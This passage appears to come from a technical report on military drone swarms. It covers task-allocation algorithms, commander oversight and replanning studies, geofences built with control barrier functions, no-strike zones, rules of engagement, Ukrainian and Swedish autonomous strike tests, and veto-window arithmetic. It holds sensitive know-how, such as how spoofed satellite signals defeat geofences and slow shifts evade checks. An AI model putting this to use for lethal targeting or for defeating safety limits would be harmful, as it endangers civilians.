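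The rule also needs a goal, such as the shortest total flight time, which saves battery power, or the earliest finish, which gets the commander a complete survey sooner. In this example, one assignment is best on both counts. But if A needed 8.5 minutes to reach site 2, sending it there would increase total flight time from 13 to 13.5 minutes and finish the survey half a minute earlier. A person has to choose between these goals, and that person may be a programmer working long before the mission.

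A small change can alter the whole assignment. Suppose a headwind slows A's flight to site 2. The best plan stays the same as long as that flight takes no more than 8 minutes. Beyond that, the plan's total exceeds the alternative's 13 minutes and the drones swap sites, even though nothing about B or site 1 has changed. In a large swarm, one slow drone could set off a chain of swaps.

Designers can limit this by requiring a new plan to beat the current one by some margin. With a 10 percent margin, the drones don't swap until A's time to site 2 reaches about 9.4 minutes. This gives the commander a steadier plan but can add up to 1.4 minutes of flight time.

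### Solving the table centrally

Ten drones and ten sites allow 3,628,800 one-to-one assignments. A central planner can find the best one without trying them all. A standard technique, the Hungarian method, solves the two-drone example in three steps:

1. Subtract the smallest number in each row from that row. A's times become 0 and 1, and B's become 0 and 4.
2. Do the same for each column. The site 2 column becomes 0 and 3.
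3. Find zeros that give each drone a different site. These are A with site 2 and B with site 1.

The subtracted numbers (4, 5 and 1) add up to 10, the total flight time of the best plan. No other plan can be shorter, because none of the remaining numbers is negative. Larger tables often need more rounds of subtraction.

### Auctions among the drones

Drones without a central planner can hold an auction, as they did for the rooms in the building search. A widely used method is the consensus-based bundle algorithm, or CBBA, which *Event-Triggered Adaptive Consensus for Multi-Robot Task Allocation* (2026) describes as a cornerstone of the field. It works like this:

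1. Each drone builds an ordered list of tasks, called a bundle, by repeatedly adding the task that most improves its own plan.
2. It bids on each task the amount by which the task improves the plan.
3. Neighboring drones exchange bids, and the highest bidder keeps the task.
4. A drone that loses a task also drops every task it added afterward, because those bids assumed that it would do the lost one.
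5. The drones build new bundles and bid again until nothing changes.

The drones need to know only one another's bids, not one another's positions or routes. Cummings, How and colleagues report in *The Impact of Human–Automation Collaboration in Decentralized Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Control* that, in a system built at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), CBBA could plan ten tasks for four vehicles in under a second. They note that the auction is guaranteed to end without two vehicles claiming the same task, provided messages can get from any vehicle to any other.

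A plan without conflicts isn't necessarily the best plan. If drones A and B can each hold only one task and the shorter flight time wins, both bid for site 1. A wins with 4 minutes to B's 5, B takes site 2, and the total flight time is 13 minutes. The nearest-first rule gives the same result, which is 3 minutes more than the total with a central planner.

*Event-Triggered Adaptive Consensus* describes a variant for large swarms that divides the drones into geographic clusters and solves a smaller problem in each. This reduces the communication needed to reach agreement, but presumably misses some good matches across cluster boundaries.

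### When messages get lost

If B never receives A's winning bid, both drones fly to site 1 and neither flies to site 2. If B also misses the report that A has arrived, it surveys the same site a minute later.

Such failures are likely even with moderately bad radio links. If each copy of a message has a 25 percent chance of getting lost, a drone that announces a claim once to three others reaches all of them only 42 percent of the time. Announcing it three times raises this to 95 percent if the losses are independent. But repetition helps little against a jammer that blocks all three attempts.

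Drones can avoid bidding if each one solves the whole table itself and carries out its own part of the answer. This works only if their tables match. Suppose A estimates its flight to site 2 at 7.9 minutes, while B, working from an older position report, puts A's flight at 8.1. A calculates that it should take site 2, but B calculates that A should take site 1 and B should take site 2. Both fly to site 2, and neither surveys site 1, even though each drone solved its table correctly and the two estimates differ by only 12 seconds.

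*Decentralized Multi-Robot Task Allocation Under Degraded Communication* (Lott and Honary, 2026) compared six methods in 112,500 simulated missions, each with four robots that had to visit ten targets on a grid. The simulations included random message loss, bursts of loss and signals that weakened with distance.

In a separate test, the robots had to agree on a complete plan before moving. A plan counted as viable if it included every target exactly once, and as stable if it then stopped changing. Two methods produced viable, stable plans under every condition tested with ten targets. In one, each robot solves the whole table with a version of the Hungarian method. In the other, each robot predicts what nearby robots will do, then checks its predictions against their messages. Three methods, including a version of CBBA designed for irregular communication, became less reliable as message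 loss increased.

The test was easy for the Hungarian method because every robot started with the same complete information and sent no allocation messages that could be lost. The full missions were a fairer test because robots could miss reports about one another, but the method still did well. Its longest route averaged 24.8 steps across the conditions with poor communication, close to the best method's 24.5. Robots using it also sent the fewest messages for the distance traveled.

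Real jamming could be worse than these simulations, because Lott and Honary never dropped the messages that prevent collisions, and a jammer would block those too. *Bundle Length Tradeoffs in Decentralized Multi-Robot Task Allocation Under Degraded Communications* (2026) points out that engineers often tune an algorithm for good communication and keep the same settings when they simulate a bad network. A military could make the same mistake by tuning its swarm on a test range without jamming.

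### What a person can control

A commander can oversee allocation without assigning every drone. The simplest way is to approve a plan before it takes effect. If the plan specifies each drone's assignment, a change in the wind can make it outdated within minutes. The commander can instead approve only the list of tasks, which lets the drones swap tasks among themselves, but then the commander may not know which drone will go where.

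The commander can influence the plan by setting priorities, but can't dictate it that way. Suppose the commander wants a drone at site 1 quickly and tells the software to count each minute of the flight there as two. The best plan still sends B to site 1 and A to site 2. The drones swap only when site 1 counts for more than four times as much as site 2. A priority slider could therefore seem to do nothing over most of its range and then suddenly change the plan.

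Locking an assignment is more direct. A commander who wants A at site 1, perhaps because A has the better camera, can fix that pairing and let the software assign the rest. In this example, the lock adds 3 minutes to the total, and a good display would show this increase before the commander confirms the lock. The software should also raise an alarm if a locked drone fails, because otherwise its task could go undone while other drones are free.

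The commander can also ask why the software chose a plan. A useful answer compares it with the plan the commander expected: "If A took site 1, B would need 9 minutes to reach site 2, and the total would rise from 10 minutes to 13." It could add that the drones will swap sites if A's flight to site 2 takes longer than 8 minutes. A central planner can produce this answer by solving the table again with A locked to site 1. An auction is harder to explain because each drone computes its own bids, and any single drone may not have the data needed to explain the whole plan.

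The MIT system got around this by running a central copy of the planner at the operator's station. Operators could drag an extra task into the plan and see the result before sending anything to the vehicles. Colored shapes let them compare the current plan, the software's proposal and their own version by how much area the vehicles would search and how many tasks of each priority they would complete. If a task didn't fit, it popped back out of the plan. The operator could then tell that time, fuel or a more important task stood in the way, but not which one.

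### Choosing a target and choosing a drone

With armed drones, the most important decision to reserve for a person is which targets to attack. If a commander has selected two targets, the software's choice of which drone goes to each is mostly scheduling. The US directive on autonomous weapons similarly defines a semi-autonomous weapon by whether an operator selects the targets.

Choosing targets and assigning drones are harder to separate when drones are scarce. If a commander approves three targets but has only two drones, the assignment determines which target the swarm leaves alone. If the drones carry different payloads, the assignment can also affect the danger to people nearby. And if drones bid on objects they found and classified themselves, the winning bid determines the target as well as the drone. The commander can keep more control over the choice of targets by ranking the approved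 ones, limiting which drones may attack each one, and requiring a new approval before the software adds a target.

### How often to ask the operator

An operator who has to approve every new plan can get too many requests for approval. Researchers at MIT studied this with a simulation in which one operator supervised two search drones, an armed drone and an uncrewed boat. The operator classified targets as hostile, friendly or unknown, set priorities, added search areas, and approved weapon launches and each new task list. The vehicles used the consensus-based bundle algorithm (CBBA) to divide the tasks among themselves.

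*The Role of Human-Automation Consensus in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling* (Cummings, Clare and Hart, 2010) found that rapid replanning can overload operators and make the whole system perform worse. The study's software could typically find a better plan every 10 seconds, but the researchers held most of these plans back and prompted operators to look at a new one every 30, 45 or 120 seconds. Each of the 31 participants worked at all three intervals, in ten-minute sessions.

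Only nine participants consistently looked at new plans when the software prompted them. They outperformed the others, and they changed about 30 percent of the plans it proposed. Cummings and colleagues compared these nine with an operator who immediately accepted every plan and never added a search area. The nine found up to 50 percent more targets. They also searched up to 30 percent more ground when prompts came every 30 or 45 seconds, but not significantly more when prompts came every 120 seconds. The nine made no measurable difference to how well the vehicles tracked known targets or how many hostile targets they destroyed.

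This pattern makes sense, because people can guess where a target might be hiding, while tracking depends on fast calculation. However, the comparison overstates the benefit of human supervision, because it leaves out the 22 participants who performed worse and because the obedient operator did nothing to guide the search. It therefore doesn't separate the benefit of editing the software's plans from the benefit of adding new search areas.

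The nine were busy 44 percent of the time on average, with no significant difference between the intervals. This is well below the 70 percent at which earlier research found that performance can drop sharply. So the harm from frequent prompts seems to depend partly on how people respond to them.

In a follow-up experiment, Clare, Maere and Cummings let 29 people choose how often the software prompted them (*Assessing operator strategies for real-time replanning of multiple unmanned vehicles*, 2012). Each person had a dial to set the interval between prompts from 1 to 360 seconds, and could also turn the prompts off. Each worked three 15-minute sessions, with the dial initially set to 30 seconds in one, 45 in another and 120 in the third. The table shows the average interval over a session, leaving out sessions in which the operator turned the prompts off.

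| Starting interval | Mean of the session averages | Median of the session averages |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 65 seconds | 30 seconds |
| 45 seconds | 70 seconds | 45 seconds |
| 120 seconds | 102 seconds | 93 seconds |

People used the dial in 62 percent of sessions, but the starting value still strongly influenced the settings they chose. Operators found the fewest targets and tracked them for the least time when the dial started at 30 seconds, and they destroyed the most hostile targets when it started at 45. This time, neither their measured workload nor their own ratings of it differed significantly between starting values.

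The starting interval didn't significantly affect how often operators opened the planning screen either. The interruptions may therefore have done more harm than the replanning itself, though the experiment didn't test this directly. An earlier report on the adjustable prompts, *Assessing Operator Strategies for Adjusting Replan Alerts in Controlling Multiple Unmanned Vehicles* (Maere and Clare, 2010), found that more replanning led the system to destroy more targets but track them less well. The best interval therefore depends on the mission's purpose, and whoever sets the default has more influence than operators' ability to adjust it suggests.

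All of this work used four vehicles. A swarm of a hundred would produce many more changes, and a commander couldn't review each one. It would make more sense for the software to interrupt the commander when it drops a task, breaks a lock or proposes a new target, and to let drones swap equivalent tasks without approval.

### When the allocator picks the wrong drones

The MIT operators could let the software choose the vehicle because any choice was acceptable, but the CCAST commanders sometimes needed a particular kind. Their system treated real and simulated vehicles identically, which made it easier to enlarge the swarm but also let the dispatcher send a real drone when the commander wanted a simulated one.

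On one of the first shifts with a mixed swarm, the team told a commander to launch only simulated quadcopters from the staging area. The commander knew that launching a real drone by mistake could endanger the safety spotters working in the field, and so had to fall back on selecting the drones by hand, which was tedious and error-prone.

The problem came back in the last shift of the final experiment. The radio network kept failing, so the team added 50 simulated vehicles. Some real vehicles were back in contact by then, but the commanders weren't supposed to use them. Adams and colleagues report that both commanders found it stressful to choose simulated vehicles then. The display marked each simulated drone with a dashed gray box, but the commanders still had to check for it on every drone they chose.

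The dispatcher's cost table had no rule to make certain choices impossible. An allocator can exclude a drone by giving it an infinite cost for every task, so that it is never sent, however much flight time it would save. (Keeping a drone out of a forbidden area requires a limit on its route instead.) With a single control for "simulated vehicles only", the commanders could have excluded a whole class of vehicles once, before giving any orders, and gone back to automatic selection, which would have spared them most of the work.

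The same fault could occur without simulated drones. A commander might want to hold back drones that are due for repair, belong to another unit or are sitting next to a maintenance crew. If the allocator doesn't have this information, it may choose one of these drones because it is the nearest suitable one.

### Swarm software in Ukraine

Ukrainian forces use software from a local company, Swarmer, to divide some of these decisions in combat. A typical mission has three drones, one for reconnaissance and two to drop bombs. Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukrainian forces using drone swarms that autonomously locate and strike targets* (2025), which relays reporting by *The Wall Street Journal*, describes a crew made up of a planner, a navigator and an operator. A conventional setup would need nine people instead of three.

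This takes far fewer people, but it still comes to one person per drone. SAN's *Ukraine deploys AI-powered drone swarms against Russian forces* reports that some missions have used up to eight drones and that tests have reached 25. If a crew of three handled eight, there would be fewer than three drones per person, far short of one soldier commanding a hundred.

The published accounts divide the decisions roughly as follows:

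| Decision | Who makes it |
|---|---|
| Where to search | The operator |
| Whether to attack | The operator |
| Route to the target | The reconnaissance drone |
| Which drone strikes, and when | The bomb-carrying drones |
| Who takes over if a drone fails | The drones |

The last entry comes from Forces News' *AI-powered swarms that pick their own targets*. Despite that headline, accounts of how the system works mostly describe drones choosing their roles and timing after a person has ordered an attack.

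It is less clear who selects the target. According to Ukrainska Pravda, the reconnaissance drone identifies it, and the operator commands the drones to attack once they have located it. If the operator looks at the target before giving that command, a person has approved it, and the drones decide only how to carry out the attack. If the operator gives the command in advance, the drones attack whatever their software identifies in the search area. In Mind.ua's *Lords of the Swarm*, Swarmer's founders support the first reading, saying that the software suggests the best way to reach a target and a human makes the final decision to strike. They are describing their own product, and they don't say what the operator sees or how often operators reject a target.

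Estimates of how much Ukraine uses the software also vary. Swarmer's founder, Serhii Kupriienko, told Defense One (2025) that soldiers using it had carried out more than 70,000 operations, while SAN reports more than 10,000 missions. One Ukrainian officer said his unit had used it more than a hundred times in a year. These figures may count different things, since the software can help with planning or navigation on a mission without several drones dividing up an attack.

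*The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision*, an analysis from the British defense think tank RUSI, argues that swarms have not fought on any meaningful scale in Ukraine. It instead calls current technology "single operator, multi-platform," meaning one person runs several drones that may share little intelligence as a group. Swarmer's missions seem to fall between the two. The drones coordinate, so they count as a swarm, but with only three of them, a person can still check how tasks are allocated.

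Swarmer wants to go much further. A headline in Kryzhanivska (2026, in *Drone warfare in Ukraine*) quotes its goal as replacing all drone operators. The company told Mind.ua that it could technically launch 100 drones, but that the main challenge was teaching them to communicate with one another. Kryzhanivska saw clear progress toward drones that work together on the battlefield, but found nobody willing to predict when the change would be complete.

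## Encoding geofences, no-strike zones and rules of engagement

Before the drones divide up tasks, a commander can rule out some actions for all of them, such as crossing a border or attacking near a hospital. Software can enforce a limit only if it has data to check the limit against. The table lists five kinds of limit, roughly from easiest to hardest to encode.

| Limit | What the software checks | What can go wrong |
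|---|---|---|
| A boundary | The drone's position | The position is wrong |
| A time limit | A clock | Very little |
| A list of protected places | Where a weapon would land | The list is old or incomplete |
| A condition on target type | What the camera shows | The software misidentifies the object |
| Proportionality | Expected civilian harm against expected military advantage | Both estimates are poor, and they share no scale |

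### The geofence condition

A geofence that reacts only when a drone crosses the line reacts too late. A better one limits how fast the drone may approach. Engineers describe the permitted area with a function h(x), where x is the drone's state, such as its position and velocity. The function is positive inside the area, zero on the boundary and negative outside. For a straight boundary, h can simply be the distance to the line in meters. The controller then allows only moves that satisfy

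dh/dt ≥ −αh

Here dh/dt is the rate at which h changes, which is negative when the drone approaches the line. The designer chooses α, a positive number that sets how early the drone has to slow down. If α is 0.25 per second, a drone 80 meters from the line may approach at up to 20 meters per second. At 40 meters the limit is 10 meters per second, and at 8 meters it is 2. On the line, h is zero, so the drone may fly along the line or back inside but not across. If a gust pushes it outside, h turns negative and the condition requires it to return.

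A function used in this way is called a control barrier function. *Onboard Safety Guarantees for Racing Drones* (2022) applies one to geofencing at high speed. The controller picks the command that satisfies the condition and is closest to the one it received from a pilot or other software. Suppose the boundary is 20 meters to the east, and the flight planner's command is 12 meters per second east and 16 north. The condition allows only 5 meters per second east, so the drone flies 5 east and 16 north and slides along the fence. This suits a swarm because the commander doesn't have to deal with forty refused orders. The display should still mark the drones whose courses the fence has changed.

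The guarantee fails if the drone can't brake hard enough. With α at 0.25, a drone slowing from 20 meters per second must brake at 5 meters per second squared. Doubling α would let it keep full speed until it was 40 meters from the line, but it would then have to brake twice as hard.

Winged aircraft can't stop in midair, so they need another way to stay inside a geofence. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes software that repeatedly predicts the path the aircraft would take if it began a prepared escape maneuver at that moment. The pilot has full control as long as the predicted path stays well within every limit. As the margin shrinks, the software blends in more of the maneuver, and when no margin remains, it overrides the pilot completely.

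The US Air Force Test Pilot School helped the team fly this software on a modified F-16, in 14 test scenarios over five flights. The software enforced altitude limits, g-force limits and a geofence, separately and in combination. The pilot tried to break them and failed every time. This is good evidence that a barrier can hold against bad commands, whether they come from a person or a program, although the tests involved only one aircraft.

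Where the limit is in the software also matters. According to BAE Systems' *How AI can help frontline drone operators*, the drones keep geofencing and collision avoidance in low-level mechanisms that the company's AI controller cannot access or override. The separate safety layer in *PEACE* is a similar precaution against misread orders.

### How far from the line to turn back

A real drone reacts late and has an imperfect estimate of its position. If it flies at speed v, takes t seconds to react, brakes at rate a and may be e meters from where its software places it, it needs a margin of

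vt + v²/2a + e

A drone flying at 20 meters per second travels 10 meters during a 0.5-second delay and another 40 while braking at 5 meters per second squared. With 10 meters added for position error, it has to start turning back 60 meters before the line. If a tailwind raises its ground speed to 25 meters per second, the margin increases to 85 meters. At 40 meters per second, the margin is 190 meters.

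These margins take up a lot of space. In a square field 200 meters wide, a drone flying at 20 meters per second can use only the central 80-meter square, or 16 percent of the area. At 5 meters per second, the margin drops from 60 meters to 15, and the drone can use 72 percent. A tight boundary therefore limits how fast a drone can fly in practice.

A no-strike zone is an area or object that must not be attacked. A drone can bomb one without entering it. A bomb released from 80 meters up by a drone flying at 20 meters per second falls for about four seconds and lands about 80 meters ahead of the release point, ignoring air resistance. The software therefore has to check the predicted point of impact as well as the drone's position, with a margin for aiming error and the blast radius.

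### When satellite positioning fails

If an enemy jams satellite positioning, a drone can estimate its movement from motion sensors or compare camera images with a stored map. The motion estimate drifts over time, and snow or darkness can prevent the camera images from matching the map. Suppose the position error starts at 10 meters and grows by 1 meter every second. After 40 seconds the error is 50 meters, and a drone flying at 20 meters per second needs a margin of 100 meters to cover both the error and its braking distance. Only the exact center of the 200-meter field is that far from every edge, so the drone has no room to fly. A hovering drone needs no braking distance, but after another 50 seconds the position error alone reaches 100 meters.

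The designers have to choose what the drone does before then. It can land, which may let the enemy capture it, or climb in the hope of regaining a signal, which exposes it. It can also keep flying on its best estimate of its position, but then the geofence no longer guarantees that it stays within bounds.

False satellite signals are worse, because the software may not detect a problem. If they shift a drone's apparent position 300 meters to the west, a drone on the eastern boundary seems to be 300 meters inside it. The condition then allows it to cross the line at full speed. The software can guard against this by comparing satellite positions with motion-sensor readings and flagging sudden jumps, though an attacker may evade these checks by shifting the position slowly.

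Arab News' *Ukrainian drone pilots turn a military exercise in Sweden* reports recent drone incursions along Russia's border with NATO, some by Ukrainian drones that Russian jamming had sent off course. A geofence would not have stopped those drones if it relied on the same faulty position data.

### Clocks, lists and cameras

A drone can obey a time limit even when jamming cuts it off from its operators, because a typical quartz clock drifts by less than a tenth of a second in an hour. The software has to allow for the time a weapon takes to reach its target. If attacks must end at 2:00 p.m. and the weapon takes 20 seconds to arrive, the last release is at 1:59:40.

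A list of protected places puts a circle around each hospital or school, using the same geometry as a boundary. The calculation is easy, but somebody has to keep the list up to date. A clinic that opened in a basement this morning isn't on it, and an ambulance has no fixed position to list.

Rules about which types of target a drone may attack depend on image recognition. Pixel Magazine's *Start-up da NATO leva IA autónoma a drones de reconhecimento e ataque* (2026) describes a demonstration by the Swedish company Scaleout Systems in which the screen showed a military vehicle with an identification probability of 89 percent, and the drone then fired automatically. The share of attacked objects that are military also depends on what else is in the area, so it can differ from 89 percent.

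Suppose the software recognizes 90 percent of missile launchers and mistakes 2 percent of civilian trucks for launchers. In an area with 5 launchers and 500 trucks, it would on average flag 4.5 launchers and 10 trucks, so 69 percent of the flagged vehicles would be civilian. If a planner redraws the area to exclude the main road, leaving all 5 launchers but only 25 trucks, the same software would on average flag 4.5 launchers and 0.5 trucks, and the civilian share would drop to 10 percent.

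### Rules about order and number

Some rules concern the order of events. Linear temporal logic, the notation that some orchestrators use for plans, can express them. One rule in *Multirobot Coordination with Counting Temporal Logics* (2018) is that robots must not enter region A before visiting region B, which is

¬A U B

where ¬ means "not" and U means "until." Suppose A is a village and B is a hill from which a drone can see whether there are civilians in the streets. The software can enforce the rule with a switch that has two positions. At first it blocks every route into the village, and once a drone has visited the hill, it lifts the block.

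The formula requires only a visit to the hill, so it is satisfied even if the drone sees a crowd from there. The visit also permanently lifts the block on entering the village, so the drones could enter hours later, when the streets have filled up. A safer rule would require a survey within the last few minutes that found no civilians, which would need a timed form of the logic.

The rule is also ambiguous for a swarm, because it could require all 40 drones to visit the hill or only one of them. If one visit is enough, the other 39 drones need a message confirming it, and any drone that misses the message should stay out of the village.

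Other limits apply only to the group, such as "no more than three drones over the market." A drone can't check this from its own position alone. *Multirobot Coordination with Counting Temporal Logics* introduces a two-layer logic for such limits. The inner layer describes what a single robot does, such as flying over the market. The outer layer counts the robots doing it and can set a minimum or maximum. If N is the number of drones over the market, the rule is G(N ≤ 3), where G means "always."

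A limit of three drones over the market is hard to enforce when messages arrive late. If two drones are already there and two others each calculate that there is room for one more, both enter and the total is four. A common solution is to create three electronic permits and let a drone enter only while it holds one. But if a drone with a permit loses contact, the software must either leave that permit unused or issue a replacement, which could put a fourth drone over the market if the missing drone is still there.

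A limit on the swarm's total attacks matters more than a limit on each drone. If each of twenty drones may drop one bomb on a district, every drone can obey its limit while the district receives twenty bombs. A planner who wants at most six can arm only six drones with one bomb each. This works without radio contact, but drones in one place may run out of bombs while an armed drone waits elsewhere.

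### The ethical governor

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, also tried to encode distinction and proportionality. Distinction means telling fighters from civilians, and proportionality means weighing expected civilian harm against expected military advantage. In *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009), he proposed an "ethical governor," named after the device that keeps a steam engine from running too fast.

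The governor is a program between the weapon and the software that chooses actions. It blocks an attack if any prohibition applies, such as a ban on firing into a cemetery. It also blocks the attack unless an order requires it, so the weapon doesn't fire in situations the rules don't cover. If the attack passes both tests, the governor searches for a combination of weapon, aim point and release position that would probably destroy the target with an acceptable level of civilian harm. The acceptable level depends on the target's military importance. If no combination qualifies, the weapon doesn't fire.

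Arkin argued that robots might eventually obey the laws of war better than soldiers do. A robot has no fear or anger, and it doesn't have to shoot first to protect itself.

The ban on firing into a cemetery is easy to apply because cemeteries are on maps. Critics, including the roboticist Noel Sharkey, object that distinction and proportionality depend on context that no map contains. A man with a rifle might be a fighter, a shepherd guarding his animals or a soldier about to surrender. The military value of a fuel truck can fall within an hour if the bridge ahead of it collapses. To judge proportionality, the governor needs numbers for the importance of the target and the likely civilian deaths. If planners allow two deaths for a radar and the software predicts 1.8, the attack goes ahead, although neither number is precise enough to support a decision based on a difference of 0.2.

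This objection is convincing for proportionality. The governor only moves the judgment to whoever enters the numbers before the flight, and that person knows less about the scene than someone looking at it.

Simple limits can still reduce the harm without any such calculation. Redrawing the area in the truck example cut the expected number of misidentified trucks from 10 to 0.5. A ten-minute limit leaves less time for people to arrive, and restricting targets to radar vehicles excludes people on foot, as long as the recognition software works. These limits help most when a person has chosen a place and time in which few civilians could be present, and much less in a town.

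A reported Ukrainian test used little more than an area limit. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026) cites a senior figure in Ukraine's defense industry, who said that about two years earlier drones had been set to destroy anything in a given area. Smith, in *Fully Autonomous Killer Drones, update*, identifies him as the drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy and reports that the drones were out of contact once they began searching. The limit protected only people outside the area, not a medic or a surrendering soldier inside it. Small Wars Journal (2026) describes the test as a one-off and notes that Ukraine's rules currently prohibit fully autonomous targeting at the final stage.

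### A Swedish drone inside a human-drawn map

In a Swedish test in January 2026, software chose a drone's target within limits set by people. InternetUA's *Без втручання людей* (2026) reports that the drone flew over a snowy test range, detected several objects, ranked an armored engineering vehicle as the most valuable and dropped explosives on it. The drone was an ALMA, which 24 Канал's *Шведський стартап розробив малу ШІ-модель для автономного розпізнавання й атаки цілей дронами* (2026) describes as a BAE Systems Bofors project for cheap autonomous attack drones. Scaleout supplied the AI.

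The developer's main account, Scaleout's *From Detection to Autonomous Action* (2026), explains how the software chose targets. The software gives every detected object a weighted score, keeps a ranked list and passes the top target to the navigation software. Operators can set the criteria for each mission. If the drone loses sight of its target, it flies to the last known position and searches again. If a more valuable target appears, the drone can switch to it without anyone's approval.

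A ranked list always has a top entry, even if every object on it is a tractor, so the software also needs a minimum standard below which it attacks nothing. A small change in the ranking weights could send the drone to a different vehicle.

It is not publicly known who drew the limits. *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (Amir, 2026) reports that the drone relied on a human-drawn map. InternetUA reports that people defined the mission, set the parameters and pressed the button to start, but doesn't specify whether they worked for Scaleout, BAE or the Swedish military. Scaleout's account covers the ranking criteria but not the map. Uppsala University's *Uppsala innovation in cyber security to help NATO* (2025) reports that NATO's technology accelerator, DIANA, selected Scaleout for a reconnaissance project. This is NATO's only known connection, and it doesn't mean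 NATO set the limits for the strike.

A person could probably have stopped the attack, though it is unclear how late. InternetUA reports that a pilot stood by with the link to the drone open throughout but never intervened, so this was a test with a human on the loop. Scaleout stresses that the drone needed no connection or operator during the pursuit, which is consistent with the link being open but unused. The test is therefore evidence that the software can find and attack a vehicle by itself, but not that cutting the link would be safe.

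The accounts also differ on some details. Scaleout names the aircraft as an Airolit S1 and lists its target types as missile launchers, command vehicles and radar vehicles, but not engineering vehicles. It reports that position estimates came within 1 to 2 meters of the target. That is accurate enough to keep an attack inside a boundary, but it helps only if the software has identified the right vehicle. The test used a single drone on a prepared range, so it didn't show how several drones would share limits or what the software would do around civilian traffic.

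### Old data, conflicting rules and changes in flight

Every limit except a time limit depends on data that go out of date. A person walking at 1.5 meters per second covers 900 meters in ten minutes, so a survey that found an empty street soon becomes unreliable. The software can give each survey an expiry time and treat the area as unsurveyed after that.

Scaleout (2024) warns that recognition models trained on older data also become less effective as a situation changes. It proposes that each ground station train on its own battalion's images and share the changes to the model, but not the images. Scaleout later added that its platform can send an updated model to a whole swarm without manual intervention. This helps against new camouflage, but it can also change what counts as a target overnight without anyone editing the rules. If one battalion labels a civilian vehicle wrongly, the mistake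 could spread to the others. A sensible precaution is to test each new model on a fixed set of images of ambulances, tractors and other things the swarm must not attack.

Rules can also contradict one another. Suppose drones must stay below 100 meters and at least 30 meters above any roof. Over an 80-meter tower, no altitude satisfies both rules. With Singletary and colleagues' method, engineers can combine limits into one function, for example by using the smallest margin. A drone 30 meters from a border and 12 meters below its ceiling then has a combined margin of 12 meters. Over the tower, the combined margin is negative at every altitude, so a planner can find the conflict before takeoff and route the drones around it.

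A swarm needs a fixed order of priority for when a task conflicts with a prohibition. If drones must stay above a convoy and out of a school zone, and the convoy drives past the school, the drones should stay out of the zone even if the convoy loses its cover. An armed drone should hold fire by default in any unresolved conflict. This default is harder to apply to weapons that can't turn back, such as the Golden Horde bombs, which follow preloaded rules.

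When limits change in flight, a good arrangement is to let the swarm commander add a no-strike zone at once but allow only the headquarters that set a zone to remove it. The drones can enforce this by rejecting any change that lacks the right digital signature. If a headquarters moves a zone from one building to another, the drones should protect both buildings until every drone has confirmed the change.

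If a new no-strike zone reaches only 30 of a swarm's 40 drones, the other ten can still attack the clinic the zone was meant to protect. To prevent this, a headquarters can make permission to attack expire after two minutes and renew it only for drones with the current list of no-strike zones. A drone that misses the update then loses its permission within two minutes. But an enemy can also disarm the swarm by jamming it for two minutes, so a military that expects jamming will be tempted to make the permission last longer.

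## How long a person has to veto an engagement

Limits loaded in advance can't prevent every mistake, so some designs also give a person a last chance to stop an attack. The veto window is the time between a system announcing an action and the last moment a person can stop it.

Suppose a drone's camera first spots a truck 840 meters away, and the drone flies toward it at 20 meters per second. The drone arrives 42 seconds later, but the commander has only part of that time to veto the engagement.

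| Part | Seconds |
|---|---|
| The software classifies the truck as a target | 3 |
| The proposal travels to the commander's screen | 2 |
| The commander notices it | 1 |
| The commander studies the image and the map | 4 |
| The commander decides | 1 |
| Time to spare | 24 |
| The stop command travels to the drone | 2 |
| The drone is too close to turn away | 5 |

The commander has 30 seconds to veto the engagement. Review takes 6 of them, leaving 24 to spare. If the drone flies twice as fast, it arrives in 21 seconds, and the other delays still take 12, so the window shrinks to 9. At the original speed, a camera that recognizes the truck from twice as far away would lengthen the window to 72 seconds, so better sensors can give a commander more time than a faster radio link can.

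A slow link can use up the veto window without the commander knowing. During the network trouble at Fort Campbell, the commanders' display was at least half a minute behind, as long as the whole window in this example. An on-screen countdown should therefore be based on the drone's expected arrival time, not on when the message appears.

One second is also an optimistic estimate of how long a commander takes to notice a proposal, because it assumes the commander is already looking at the screen. Major General Michael Vane, who was responsible for training US air-defense crews, described their work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic."

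### Twenty proposals at once

If 20 drones propose targets at once, a commander can check five of the proposals in 30 seconds. Under management by exception, the other 15 attacks then go ahead. Management by consent makes those 15 drones wait, and the commander needs two minutes to check all 20 proposals.

Suppose two of the twenty targets are wrong, and the commander checks five at random and judges each correctly. The commander has a 55 percent chance of missing both mistakes and only a 5 percent chance of catching both. The software could improve these odds by listing its least certain identifications first, but that wouldn't help the commander catch a mistake the software had made with high confidence.

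Requiring consent also delays correct attacks, at least 13 of which are still on hold when the 30 seconds run out. The delay hardly matters if the targets are parked trucks, but launchers that are about to fire could do so before they are hit. Four reviewers could check all twenty proposals in time, but that would use some of the staff that a swarm is supposed to save.

### A steady stream of proposals

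Proposals may also arrive one after another. Engineers can treat the operator as the server in a queue, an approach that Mobility Engineering Technology's *Queuing Model for Supervisory Control of Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles* describes for one person supervising air, surface and underwater vehicles. The simplest such model, M/M/1, rests on these assumptions:

- Proposals arrive at random, at a steady average rate λ.
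- One person reviews them in order of arrival, at an average rate μ that is higher than λ.
- Review times vary at random, with many short reviews and a few long ones (an exponential distribution).
- Every proposal stays in the queue until the person has reviewed it.

Once the queue has settled into a steady pattern, the share of proposals still unresolved after a time W is

exp(−(μ − λ)W)

If reviews take 6 seconds on average, μ is 10 per minute. With 8 proposals a minute and a 30-second window, the share of proposals still unresolved when the window closes is exp(−1), or about 37 percent. The commander is busy only 80 percent of the time, but random arrivals come in bunches, so the average proposal waits 24 seconds before its 6-second review. Reducing arrivals to 6 a minute would cut the unresolved share to 14 percent.

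This model suits management by consent, where drones wait for an answer. Under management by exception, a proposal expires after 30 seconds because it is too late to stop the attack, and the commander should move on to the next one. If expired proposals drop out at once, even in the middle of a review, the share that expires is

exp(−(μ − λ)W) / [1 + λ(1 − exp(−(μ − λ)W))/(μ − λ)]

This comes to about 10 percent, much lower than 37 percent, because the commander no longer spends time on attacks that nobody can stop. At 8 proposals a minute, about 50 attacks an hour would still go ahead without a completed review.

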